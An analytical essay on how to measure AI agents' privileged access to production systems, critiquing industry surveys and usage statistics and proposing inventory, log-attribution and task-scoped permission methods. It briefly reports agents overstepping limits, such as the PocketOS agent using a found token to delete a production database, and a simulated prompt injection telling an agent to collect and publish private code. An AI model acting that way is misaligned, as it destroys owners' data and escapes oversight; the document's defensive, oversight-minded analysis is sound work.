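Teleport's report defines the over-privileged group as organisations whose AI has more access than it needs, but the published question asked whether the AI has more access than a human would. The over-privileged group seems to be the 70% who said yes to that question, and the least-privileged group the 30% who didn't. If so, the groups' incident rates of 76% and 17% should give an overall rate of about 58% (0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%), which is close to the 59% Teleport reports. An agent with the same excessive access as a human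 engineer would then count as least privileged.

The lower rate, 17% of roughly 61 organisations, probably represents about ten. The gap is still too large to dismiss as chance, but explaining it is harder.

Companies that use AI heavily have more opportunities for incidents, and they may also give AI more access because they want it to do more. This could produce a large gap in incident rates between companies that give AI more access and those that give it less, even if access had no effect. Suppose 140 of 200 companies use AI heavily, and 80% of them have had an incident, whatever access their AI has, compared with 10% of the 60 light users.

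| Invented companies | Heavy users | Light users | Had an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more access than a human | 130 | 10 | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| AI doesn't | 10 | 50 | 13 of 60 (22%) |

Narrowing the AI's access at these companies would not prevent any incidents. The example only works if heavy use and extra access are extremely closely linked, so heavy use alone may not explain all of Teleport's result. But Teleport gives the same explanation for differences between industries. It found incident rates of 84% in financial services and 36% in the industry with the lowest rate, and says that financial companies are probably further along in adopting AI, not less secure. It also found a rate of 72% at organisations confident in their AI deployments, compared with 33% at the others, but this doesn't show that a company could halve its risk by becoming less confident. Teleport says that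 access predicts incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence do, but it hasn't published a comparison between companies that are alike in those respects.

The incident may also come first. A security leader who has just investigated one will have looked closely at what the AI could do, and may have discovered excess access that colleagues elsewhere haven't noticed. The same person also answered both questions in one interview, and someone already worried about the AI's access might be quicker to suspect it when something breaks. This could affect the comparison between groups because the overall 59% consists of 35% with confirmed incidents and 24% with only suspected ones, and Teleport doesn't give that split for each group.

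Teleport's "incident rate" is the share of organisations that have had or suspected at least one incident. A company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty, so the rate doesn't support Teleport's claim that organisations with properly scoped access have 4.5 times fewer incidents.

Narrowing access is still good advice, and the PocketOS case showed this without survey data. To measure how much it helps in general, a company could randomly choose some teams to have narrower access, then compare their incidents per thousand changes with those of the other teams.

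### What survives

The surveys establish that agents have this access at more companies than the few whose databases made the news. In the Alliance's sample, staff at about 100 organisations (44%) say that agents interact with cloud infrastructure. In Teleport's, about 88 organisations (43%) report that AI makes unsupervised infrastructure changes at least monthly. If the samples are biased, the percentages may be useless for estimating the share across the whole economy, but these organisations still reported the access. Some of the 88 may be describing older automation rather than agents, though it would be surprising if all of them were.

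Agents probably also often use identities made for someone or something else. In the Alliance's survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 43% reported shared service accounts and 31% reported agents working under a human user's identity. This agrees with vendors' documentation on how coding agents get their credentials. A survey question about the permissions "assigned to agents" would therefore miss much of their access.

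Respondents' admissions that they don't know what agents they have or where the credentials are also deserve some weight, although the sponsors sell visibility tools and benefit from such answers. Akeyless set a strict test by asking whether respondents knew where *all* the credentials were. But security leaders have little to gain by admitting that they can't identify their own agents, and fewer than half in Okta's survey were confident that they could.

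### Two questions that would measure it

A better survey would begin by defining an AI agent, and would tell respondents to leave out assistants that can only answer questions or retrieve information. It could then ask:

> (1) At noon on 1 October, could any AI agent in your organisation do any of the following to live systems or data: (a) change or delete data; (b) create, alter or remove infrastructure; (c) deploy code; (d) change the permissions of a person, program or agent? Include anything it could do with a credential that it held, inherited or could read. For each, answer yes, no or don't know, and say whether you checked the permissions or answered from memory. (2) How many agents could do at least one of these things at that time, and how many of those kept the access between tasks? Count copies that share a credential as one agent. Give a number, a range or "don't know".

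Question 1 is about what an agent could change rather than where it works, so it includes an agent in staging that has a production token but excludes the shop's read-only agent. Specifying a point in time prevents respondents from counting pilots they have ended or deployments they are planning. Question 2 distinguishes companies with one privileged agent from those with thousands, and standing access from access that expires when the task ends.

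The founder of PocketOS might still have answered question 1 wrongly, because he didn't know what his token could do. Asking whether he had checked would at least have distinguished his answer from verified ones. Respondents would need the questions several days in advance, since few could answer them during a telephone call. The researchers should also draw organisations at random from a business register, include small firms, and publish how many declined to answer.

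## What do usage records show about agents' actions on live systems?

A government institute, two AI companies and three software platforms have published counts of agents' tools or activity. These counts include the uneventful use that incident catalogues miss, and unlike surveys, they don't depend on security leaders' memories. They show that agents' activity has grown greatly and that a good deal of it changes things. It is harder to tell how much of it changes production, because none of the counts covers what an agent's credentials allow.

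The counts also differ in how close they come to measuring privileged access. A developer can publish a tool that deletes databases but that nobody ever installs. Someone who does install such a tool may give it a read-only login. An agent whose login has more permissions may use the tool only on a test copy.

### Published and installed tools

Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers published the tools on 19,388 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. A language model sorted them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools process it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a calendar. Fourteen people with machine-learning degrees checked samples of the labels and agreed with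 the model 81% of the time.

Action tools make up 36% of the published tools but most of the estimated use. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the two main registries for such packages, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Among tools published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

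The UK AI Security Institute's web summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%. The paper gives 27% in its abstract, results and conclusion, so that is the better figure. Several other numbers in the summary differ slightly from the paper's, and some cover a period that ends a month earlier, which suggests the institute wrote the summary from an earlier version of the data.

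The starting share of 27% is uncertain. The servers were downloaded about 80,000 times in January 2025, compared with 14 million times in February 2026, so a few packages could have changed the early percentages a lot. Stein also recorded each older server's tools only once, in October 2025. If a server began with tools that only read data and added others later, Stein counted it as having had all of them from the start, so the true starting share may have been below 27%.

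Download counts measure installations, and a single installation may lead to ten thousand calls or none. Stein cautions that the counts may mostly reflect developers trying out tools rather than using them routinely in production. The counts also leave out vendor-hosted servers, which users don't need to download.

The 65% is only a rough measure of the share of use, because Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 1,000 people install a server whose only tool reads a database, and 100 people install a browser-control server with 20 tools, all of which take actions. The first server adds 1,000 uses and the second adds 2,000, so action tools make up 67% of the counted uses even though 91% of the installations were of the read-only server.

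Downloads are also very concentrated. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of them, so mislabelling one could noticeably change the result. Most of the rise in action tools came from software that controls a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright. Download counts don't show how agents use these tools. An agent could use Playwright to test a half-finished website on a laptop, or to click through the AWS web console where its user is logged in and type "delete me" to confirm a deletion.

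### Infrastructure, databases and high-stakes tools

Stein's categories don't separate out infrastructure or deployment tools. Most of these presumably fall under software development and IT, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads but also includes search tools.

Database tools are even harder to find. The classifier's instructions list "database queries" under perception, along with monitoring and web search. But an agent can use a tool that runs any query to read a customer's record or delete the whole table, depending on what its login permits. The classifier may therefore have counted some of the most relevant tools as tools for reading.

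The study's measure of stakes rates occupations, not individual actions, so it doesn't solve this problem. It uses a US survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and the employer's reputation and money. Computer systems administration is rated medium-stakes. A tool that restarts a test server could get the same rating as one that deletes a production database, because both could support that occupation.

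A few of the high-stakes tools involve privileged access. Stein's examples include a server for Google Workspace that can manage permissions as well as send emails. Other examples involve medication, tax filing and drones, though tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less serious parts of the work. In medicine, for instance, they process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than the general pattern predicts. The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payments don't seem to have become a larger share of what developers publish.

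A later census is larger but has less information about use. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, covers 696,291 tools collected from 123,069 public servers in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but the difference may partly reflect how the tools were collected. Cohere searched seven directories, while Stein relied mainly on GitHub and one registry and left out servers that no GitHub user had starred.

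Cohere found that only 2.6% of the tools carry out a recorded work task from beginning to end. The test excludes any tool that handles one step of a longer process, so it can miss powerful tools. For example, it would probably exclude a tool that deletes storage volumes, because deleting a volume is usually one step.

Cohere states that it measured supply, not adoption. It also couldn't examine the servers that companies build for their own systems and never publish. Those private servers probably include some with access to production, since a company has little reason to publish a tool that works only on its own database.

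### The calls that agents make

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers actions that agents took, rather than tools they might have used. It draws on two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it had to judge each separately. The second source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

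Claude itself rated each API call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic didn't define every step on the scales and treats the scores as comparative, not as precise measurements.

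Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. One group, "Deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications", averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. This is the study's most direct evidence that agents change live systems. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many calls the group contains, and it can't distinguish real actions from tests. It believes many of the riskiest groups, including some in which agents appear to steal keys, are security evaluations.

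Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible on a service that handled five million calls a day, agents would take 40,000 irreversible actions daily.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the 0.8% share of calls. If an average task takes 50 calls, a million calls make up 20,000 tasks. The 8,000 irreversible calls could be spread over as many as 8,000 tasks, or 40%. They could also come from a few hundred tasks in which agents sent many emails. Anthropic sampled calls separately, so we can't tell from its data which is closer to the truth.

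An action can also be irreversible without being privileged. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which requires no control over a database or server. An agent can do serious damage even with a call that looks harmless, as in the Supabase case, and a model might have rated that call safe.

The figure for safeguards has a similar weakness. Anthropic counts restricted permissions and approval requirements as safeguards, but Claude had to infer them from the system prompt and the conversation, and couldn't inspect the policy attached to a credential. It may have missed restrictions that customers enforce elsewhere, and it may have counted restrictions that a prompt described but nobody enforced.

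Anthropic regards its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. When its staff checked Claude's labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Probably at least 27% of calls, therefore, had no human involved. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Repairing a live system is seldom among the simplest tasks, so the 67% figure is probably more relevant to it.

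In the Claude Code data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that they have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be a sensible way to supervise a long programming task, but it offers much less protection against a single destructive request. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and was over before anyone could have interrupted the agent.

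Only one figure in the study directly concerns credentials. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. A user who responds by pasting in a key widens the agent's access mid-session. Anthropic doesn't report how often users did this or what the keys gave access to, and the figure excludes cases where an agent found a key without asking.

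### Company claims about writes, databases and deployments

Three platforms have published figures on how much of their activity comes from agents. No outsider has checked these figures, and all three companies sell services for agents.

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira and the document program Confluence, says its MCP server receives more than five million tool calls every working day. Nearly a third are writes, which would be about 1.6 million a day. Atlassian hosts the server, so download counts can miss this activity.

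Agents use these writes to create tasks, update their status and record decisions. Employees depend on these records, so an agent that changed thousands of them could cause a lot of confusion. But marking a repair as finished in Jira doesn't change the system that needed repair. Atlassian's figure is good evidence that companies routinely let agents alter shared records, but weak evidence about agents' access to databases or cloud accounts.

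The data company Databricks owns Neon, a database service. Agents created 0.1% of Neon's new databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025, according to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026). *Databricks + Neon*, by Ghodsi, Tavakoli-Shiraji and colleagues, had already put the share at more than 80% in May 2025, so it seems to have risen steeply and then levelled off.

An agent that creates a database gains control of that database, but not of the company's existing records. Many of these databases may also be short-lived. Suppose a team runs its business on ten databases that people created this month, while an agent creates 40 more for tests and deletes them the same day. The agent has created 80% of the month's databases but has no access to the ten that the business uses. On an app-building platform, however, a database that an agent creates may become the app's live database, as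 it did for SaaStr. The Neon figure includes both kinds of database.

Databricks also reports that agents created 97% of Neon's branches, up from 0.1%. A branch is an isolated copy of a database for testing and development. The high share is, if anything, reassuring, because an agent that ruins a branch leaves the original database intact.

Databricks shortens the result to "80% of databases are built by AI agents" in its list of key findings, without mentioning Neon. *The State of AI Agents in 2026*, a commentary by the consultancy Smartbridge, rightly cautions against applying the numbers to all enterprise databases. Neon attracts developers who want to create databases quickly and automatically, so agents probably account for a larger share of activity there than at an older company with a few large databases.

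Figures from Vercel, which hosts web applications, are closer to production because they concern deployments. In June 2026, Vercel said coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier. In September, it still gave the share as more than 50%.

Some Vercel deployments are previews, which let people look at a change before it reaches customers. Vercel doesn't say how many of the agents' deployments are previews. If an agent triggered nine previews while correcting a page and a person then published the tenth version, agents would account for 90% of the deployments but none of the changes to production. An agent may also trigger a deployment through a pipeline, without its own Vercel credential.

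Judging by an earlier claim, Vercel may have undercounted agents' deployments. Its *Agentic Infrastructure* says that weekly deployments doubled in three months, with agents "driving the growth", and that agents initiated just over 30% of deployments by the end of that period. If weekly deployments rose from 100 to 200, agents started about 60 of the 200. They can explain at most about 60 of the extra 100, unless Vercel attributed some agents' deployments to people. If Vercel later got better at detecting agents, that would account for part of the rise in their share to more than half.

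### Which trend is best supported?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by the activity that best described each. The share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, running pipelines and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

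The operating software category roughly matches the work that requires privileged access, but it includes some work that doesn't. Monitoring may need only read access, and a student who deploys a hobby site has no customers to harm. The category also misses some relevant work because each session gets only one label. If a developer builds a feature with the agent and then asks it to deploy the result, the session probably counts as building. The study also excludes agents that run without a person in the session, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity.

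| Trend | Earlier | Later | Possible cause other than more privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of estimated use (Stein) | 27%, November 2024 | 65%, February 2026 | A few popular browser servers with many tools |
| Neon databases created by agents (Databricks) | 0.1%, October 2023 | 80%, October 2025 | More temporary databases |
| Vercel deployments triggered by agents (Vercel) | Under 3%, about December 2025 | Over half, June 2026 | More previews, or better detection of agents |
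| Claude Code sessions spent operating software (Anthropic) | 14%, October 2025 | 21%, April 2026 | New kinds of users, or more monitoring |

The best-supported trend is growth in the number of changes agents make, whatever their share of agents' activity. Monthly downloads of the servers in Stein's dataset rose about 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while action tools' share rose 2.4-fold, from 27% to 65%. Even if Stein's weighting of tools produced that entire rise in share, installations of action tools would still have grown about 175-fold.

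Some of this growth reflects the spread of MCP as a new standard, since agents could run commands and call services before it existed. Some probably comes from software that reinstalls the same package on every new virtual machine. But agents' activity also grew by measures that don't count MCP downloads. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Vercel's figures show a rise from 3% to more than half, and only a very large error could account for all of it.

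The evidence for a shift from reading to acting is weaker, though still fairly good. Stein found the shift both in company-published tools and in the full set, but both results rely on the same assumption about installations. I trust the direction of the shift more than its size.

The best evidence about work on live systems in particular is the rise from 14% to 21% in the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, because it is based on what people asked an agent to do and Anthropic used one method throughout. If the total number of sessions also increased, this work grew by more than the rise in share suggests. For example, it would have tripled if total sessions doubled. The number of these sessions in which an agent could reach customers' data depends on the login in each terminal. Anthropic's categories don't cover logins, but the organisation that issued each one can look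 it up.

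## How could one organisation count the privileged access its agents hold?

An organisation that looks up its agents' logins still has to decide whether to count agents, identities, credentials, permissions or hours. Depending on that choice, the total for the same agents can be 40 or several thousand.

A hypothetical firm has 30 engineers, each of whom runs a coding agent that inherits administrator rights over production. Agents also write some of the code that the firm's eight deployment pipelines put into production. The firm has two operations agents with their own roles, and they are the only agents listed in its register of privileged access.

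### What to count

A count of agents can overstate a firm's privileged access, because many agents can share one role and each may exist for only a few minutes. If one of the operations agents starts a fresh copy for every alert, a month with 1,000 alerts produces 1,000 agents with the same role. Doubling the alerts would double the number of agents, even though the firm had granted no new access. The count can also be too low, because one agent can act through several identities, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token.

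Identities, such as users and roles, are more stable, and the cloud provider already lists them. But counting them gives an administrator the same weight as a role that can only restart one server.

The number of credentials issued can rise when security improves. If the firm replaces its engineers' eight-hour logins with one-hour logins, the number issued in a month of 20 working days rises from 600 to 4,800, but a stolen login is useful for at most one hour instead of eight. Long-lived keys are better counted separately because they don't expire.

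Counting permissions, as pairs of an operation and a resource, comes closer to measuring what an agent could do. For an agent with administrator access, the count grows whenever someone creates a server, because administrators can act on everything. Counting the agent's tools would be a poor substitute, because a single tool on AWS's MCP server can perform any of the more than 15,000 operations in AWS's interfaces.

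The last unit is an hour during which one identity's privileges are live. Counting these hours distinguishes standing access from access issued for one task, but it is a weak guide to possible damage because a deletion can take seconds.

| Unit | How the invented firm reaches its total | Total for a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3,000 coding sessions (5 per engineer per working day) and 1,200 copies of the operations agents | 4,200 |
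| Identities | 30 engineers, 8 pipeline roles, 2 agent roles | 40 |
| Credentials | 600 engineers' logins, 320 for pipeline runs, 1,200 for operations agents | 2,120 |
| Permissions | 300 resources with 4 privileged operations each | 1,200 |
| Hours | 4,800 for engineers, 80 for pipelines, 1,440 for operations agents | 6,320 |

Identities are the best thing to count first because someone can look up each one and narrow or withdraw its access. The firm should record the permissions and hours next to each identity, since any one total can hide a change in the others. If the firm took administrator rights away from 15 engineers' agents, the number of identities would fall from 40 to 25 and the hours would fall by 2,400. The number of permissions would stay at 1,200 because the other 15 agents would still hold all of them.

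### Finding the identities that agents can use

A count then takes six steps:

1. List every identity and every long-lived key for the firm's cloud accounts, databases and code.
2. Mark those that an agent uses, inherits or can read.
3. Work out what each one permits once all policies apply.
4. Add whatever it can do by taking on another role.
5. Sort the results by action, by resource and by how easily staff could reverse the damage.
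6. Compare them with the logs.

The second step is the hardest. A post on AWS's security blog suggests tagging every role meant for agents, so that staff can list these roles across all accounts and see which lack a limit. At the invented firm, the tags would reveal only the two operations agents. The same post warns that developers often give agents their own administrator logins, shared development roles or even production roles. To find those agents, the firm has to look at the developers' machines. The settings file for an MCP server is a good place to start, because it can name the login the server will use.

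An organisation can also look for agents in its bill for AI models. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers call models from Anthropic and other companies. Since April, customers have been able to break down their Bedrock costs by the calling identity, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026). In August, AWS extended this to a second address through which programs reach the service, according to *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint* (2026). Bedrock records the caller for every request without any change to the customer's code, according to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*. A role that incurs model charges and can also change production may well belong to an agent that nobody registered.

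The bill offers an easy check for forgotten agents, but it can't give a full count. It can only suggest candidates, because model calls from a chatbot with no power over production also appear on it. The finest breakdown is by type of usage per day, so staff can't match one call to a model with one deletion. Many companies also send all their model calls through a shared gateway. AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation* explains that the bill then shows the gateway's role unless the gateway passes on tags for the callers behind it. Agents that reach their models outside Bedrock don't appear at all. If the invented firm's engineers pay for their coding agents by subscription, none of the 30 will appear on the bill.

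### Working out what each identity permits

The third step has to include limits that a role's own policies don't show. AWS customers can cap a role with a permission boundary, cap one session with a session policy, and cap a whole account with a policy set for the organisation. Within one account, and leaving aside policies attached to the resources themselves, the calculation is:

> effective permissions = (role's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation's policy) − explicit denials

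The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in both lists. Suppose a role's policies allow reading, writing and deleting, its boundary allows reading and writing, and the organisation's policy allows reading and deleting. If the session has no further limits, the role can only read. A count based on the role's policies alone would include two privileged actions, writing and deleting, that the role can't perform.

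Reading policies can also make access look narrower than it is. AWS used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, and some customers wrote policies denying those permissions. AWS says the permissions no longer have any effect, so the denials don't block anything until customers rewrite them with the current conditions. The firm should therefore test what a policy does now instead of relying on what its author intended.

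The fourth step, following chains of roles, matters because an identity may be able to take on another role or create a server that runs with one. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same authorised request to create a server can produce one that reads a single task's data or one with a much broader identity. AWS and Google Cloud require a separate permission to attach an identity to a new resource, so the firm can search for that permission. The firm then lists every role that each identity can take on, attach or trigger through a pipeline, and repeats this for each role it finds until no new ones appear. For example, an operations agent's role may only allow reading, but if the agent can take on a repair role that resizes databases, it has privileged access.

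Zhu and Wang cite a result that, in a general model of access control, no procedure can always decide whether someone could eventually acquire a given right. The firm's problem is easier because it only needs to follow the roles and rules that exist on the day of the count. But if an identity can rewrite those rules, the firm should record that identity's access as unlimited.

AWS labels help with the fifth step, sorting the results. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS classes every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Most privileged access falls under Write or Permissions management, but Write covers both restarting a server and deleting a database. Reversibility also depends on more than the action. Staff can recover a deleted database from a manual snapshot, unless the identity that deleted the database could also delete the snapshot. Provider labels can't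 show this, so the firm has to judge reversibility for each identity and resource together.

### Telling agents from people in the logs

CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, records the identity, service, action and region for each request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. If the identity was a role, AWS says staff can trace the request to whoever took on the role, or at least to that caller's account. Staff can therefore see which permissions the firm's identities used, but not whether a person or an agent was using them.

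Some log entries help identify requests made by agents. When an agent works through an MCP server that AWS manages, the server's name appears in three fields of the log entry, including the field for the calling software. Policies can also check whether a request came through the server, so the firm could let an engineer delete files but refuse the same request when it comes through the server. A firm that runs its own MCP server can modify it to attach tags, such as an access type of "AI", each time it takes on a role. The tags appear in the log entry for taking on the role, and staff use the session's name to find the requests that followed. The "invokedByDelegate" field identifies outside companies that act with access the customer has delegated to them.

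The firm can also require anyone who takes on a role to supply a source identity, which AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* introduced in 2021. This would distinguish between 30 engineers who share one administrator role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, AWS doesn't control the value, so the firm must restrict what callers can enter. CloudTrail also omits the source identity for some actions by AWS's own services. Even a correct value wouldn't show whether the engineer or the agent sent a request, because it would identify the engineer in both cases.

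The marks that identify agents appear only on requests that pass through something that adds them, so an unmarked request could have come from an agent or a person. The log also leaves out the marked requests until the customer turns on the recording of "data events". Later analysis can't separate agents' actions from people's if the log didn't record the difference, which may help to explain why most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey couldn't tell the two apart very clearly.

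Giving the agent a separate role is more reliable, and AWS recommends that this role have narrower permissions than a person in the same job would have. The firm can then identify the agent's requests by their role, provided that people don't use the role and the agent no longer has the engineer's login. A firm can also record two identities for each request. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which each agent's request carries the agent's own identity and a token from the person who delegated the work. The system allows an action only if both of them could perform it, and the log names both.

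### Three answers from one firm

The invented firm's register lists two privileged agents. Its reachable access comes to 40 identities, and a month's logs show agents using 11 of them:

| Identities | In the register | Reachable by agents | Agent use visible in the logs | Possible agent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' logins | 0 | 30 | 6 | 27 |
| Pipeline roles | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Operations agents' roles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
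| Total | 2 | 40 | 11 | 37 |

The logs show privileged changes under 27 of the 30 engineers' logins, but only six of those logins have changes marked as an agent's. The other 21 engineers may have made every change themselves or left most of the work to their agents. All eight pipelines ran, and three deployed code recorded as an agent's. Engineers may have submitted agent-written code to the other five under their own names. Agents therefore used at least 11 identities and possibly as many as 37.

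The register is accurate as a list of the agents that somebody decided to make privileged, but it misleads a manager who reads it as a list of the agents that could delete the database. The right number for that purpose is 40, because AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and an agent that made no changes last month can still make one tomorrow. The count of 11 is useful mainly as evidence that the access held by the other 29 identities isn't all theoretical, since nine of the 11 were missing from the register.

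If the firm gave the coding agents their own read-only roles and kept the administrator logins away from them, the reachable total would fall from 40 to 10. The firm could also tell from its logs which privileged changes the engineers had made, because any made under an engineer's login would be that engineer's own.

### Measuring excess

An agent's excess access is any access its tasks don't need. Logs show the permissions an agent used, which aren't necessarily the ones it needed. Suppose an agent has 200 permissions and needs 12 over a year. Last month it used 10, including one it didn't need. AWS's unused-access analyser would presumably flag the other 190. Removing them all would take away three that the agent needs later in the year, perhaps to restore a backup, and leave the one it used but didn't need.

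Frequent use of a permission doesn't justify making it permanent. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an owner review any permission an agent regularly borrows, but they treat regular use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, not that permanent access is safe.

A measure of privileged access can include how long agents hold it. Parkinson and colleagues define authority-time as the extra authority an agent holds, added up over the length of a task. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, so write access to one resource for 20 minutes comes to 60 weighted minutes. Unweighted hours would also be useful to the invented firm. If each engineer's agent needs administrator rights for two hours a month, the agents need them for 60 of the 4,800 hours they hold them, and the other 4,740 are excess.

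Weights are a matter of judgement, and researchers in two of this year's studies weight read access differently. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, puts reading a database in the highest of three risk tiers because an agent could leak the data. Parkinson and colleagues give reading the lowest weight and deal with confidentiality separately. A firm should choose weights nearer to Noyan's if it is worried about leaks, or nearer to Parkinson's if it is worried about deletion. Either way, it should also publish the unweighted count.

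### Permissions set for each task

Noyan tested whether a small language model could predict which permissions a task needs before the agent starts. The model was trained on 500 invented requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments, and tested on another 100. Each request was labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly. Each permission counts for one, two or three points according to its risk, and all 15 add up to 31.

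| What the agent receives | Average points held | Reduction from all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | None |
| Its department's permissions | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Those that the department allows and the model predicts | 4.85 | 84.4% |

The 84.4% reduction is high partly because it is measured against giving every agent every permission. Compared with departmental permissions, a more realistic alternative, the reduction is 78.3%. Removing permissions that the task needed also counts as a reduction, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

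By a stricter measure, the model still did well at removing excess. Only about 0.53 of the remaining 4.85 points were for permissions the task didn't need. But 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, and at a real company those tasks would fail or wait for a person. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a usable system must keep that share below 10% and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No version tested met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but at the same settings it left almost twice as much excess as the small model.

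Noyan also tried a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. The rules removed nothing further while the small model was working. Without the model, they reduced three departments' points by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They stopped tasks that needed only one permission of a forbidden pair because the department held both.

The permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. It covers a list of products as well as customers' personal records, so even a perfect prediction would give some tasks more access than they need. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better model. They would also improve a count of privileged access, because an inventory built on the broad permission doesn't distinguish access to a product list from access to personal records.

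The results come from one author and 100 test requests, all of them legitimate. Noyan also tested the model on the same six departments it had learned from. A cloud account has thousands of possible actions, compared with 15 in the study, so the error rates there could be quite different. The study is good evidence that departmental roles are much too broad for single tasks, but weaker evidence that software can already choose narrower permissions for each task.

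### Permissions that carry a running cost

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's access grow and shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline and can gain more access for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Each temporary grant uses part of a budget that slowly refills. A grant uses more of the budget when the permission is more powerful, when the agent makes repeated requests, and when the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to publish. The agent sees how much of the budget a step would use before choosing it. When the budget runs out, a separate program that issues the credentials withdraws all access above the baseline.

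In the paper's simulated software repair, the agent borrows read access for 12 minutes and adds write access for the last six, which counts as 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have counted as 240. Without the surcharges, the totals are 30 and 80 weighted minutes.

The budget also gives the owner a limit that can be calculated in advance:

> authority-time over a period ≤ budget at the start + refill rate × minutes + any extra the owner approves

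The simulation has a budget of 600 units and a refill rate of five units a minute. In any one hour, an agent could hold at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weighted minutes without further approval, which is equivalent to write access to five repositories for the whole hour.

In a second simulated task, hidden instructions told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The forbidden-combination rule stopped the publication, and the budget limited the agent's access to eight of 48 private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each. Parkinson and colleagues say the budget limits exposure, not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

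Nobody has yet tested the scheme on working agents, and it isn't known whether an agent would respond to the prices. The numbers were chosen to show how the scheme behaves. The limit holds only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuing program. A forgotten key in a project file would be outside the budget, so a firm would have to complete its inventory before relying on the calculation.

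### Eight months in production at Microsoft

Malik and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, evaluate their own system, which has worked in production. It controls more than 20 agents that help run network infrastructure across hundreds of data centres. Each request has to pass checks on the platform, the tool, the function, the values the agent enters, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is under way.

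They report no unauthorised writes in eight months and say the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 23% of tasks in Noyan's study, because one task can involve many operations. If a task took 50 operations and the errors were independent, this rate would interrupt about 14% of tasks.

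The absence of unauthorised writes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the design denies agents any direct writes to the core platform or to network devices. For these most dangerous systems, the result mainly confirms that the denial worked. A harmful change that the policy allowed also wouldn't count as unauthorised. It is unclear how active the agents are, since the paper's summary gives thousands of operations a day for agents and automated workflows together, while its table of results gives 450 a day for the agents.

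The restrictions also require a person to have an active session, because every action the agent takes depends on that person's authority. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem when an incident happens after hours.

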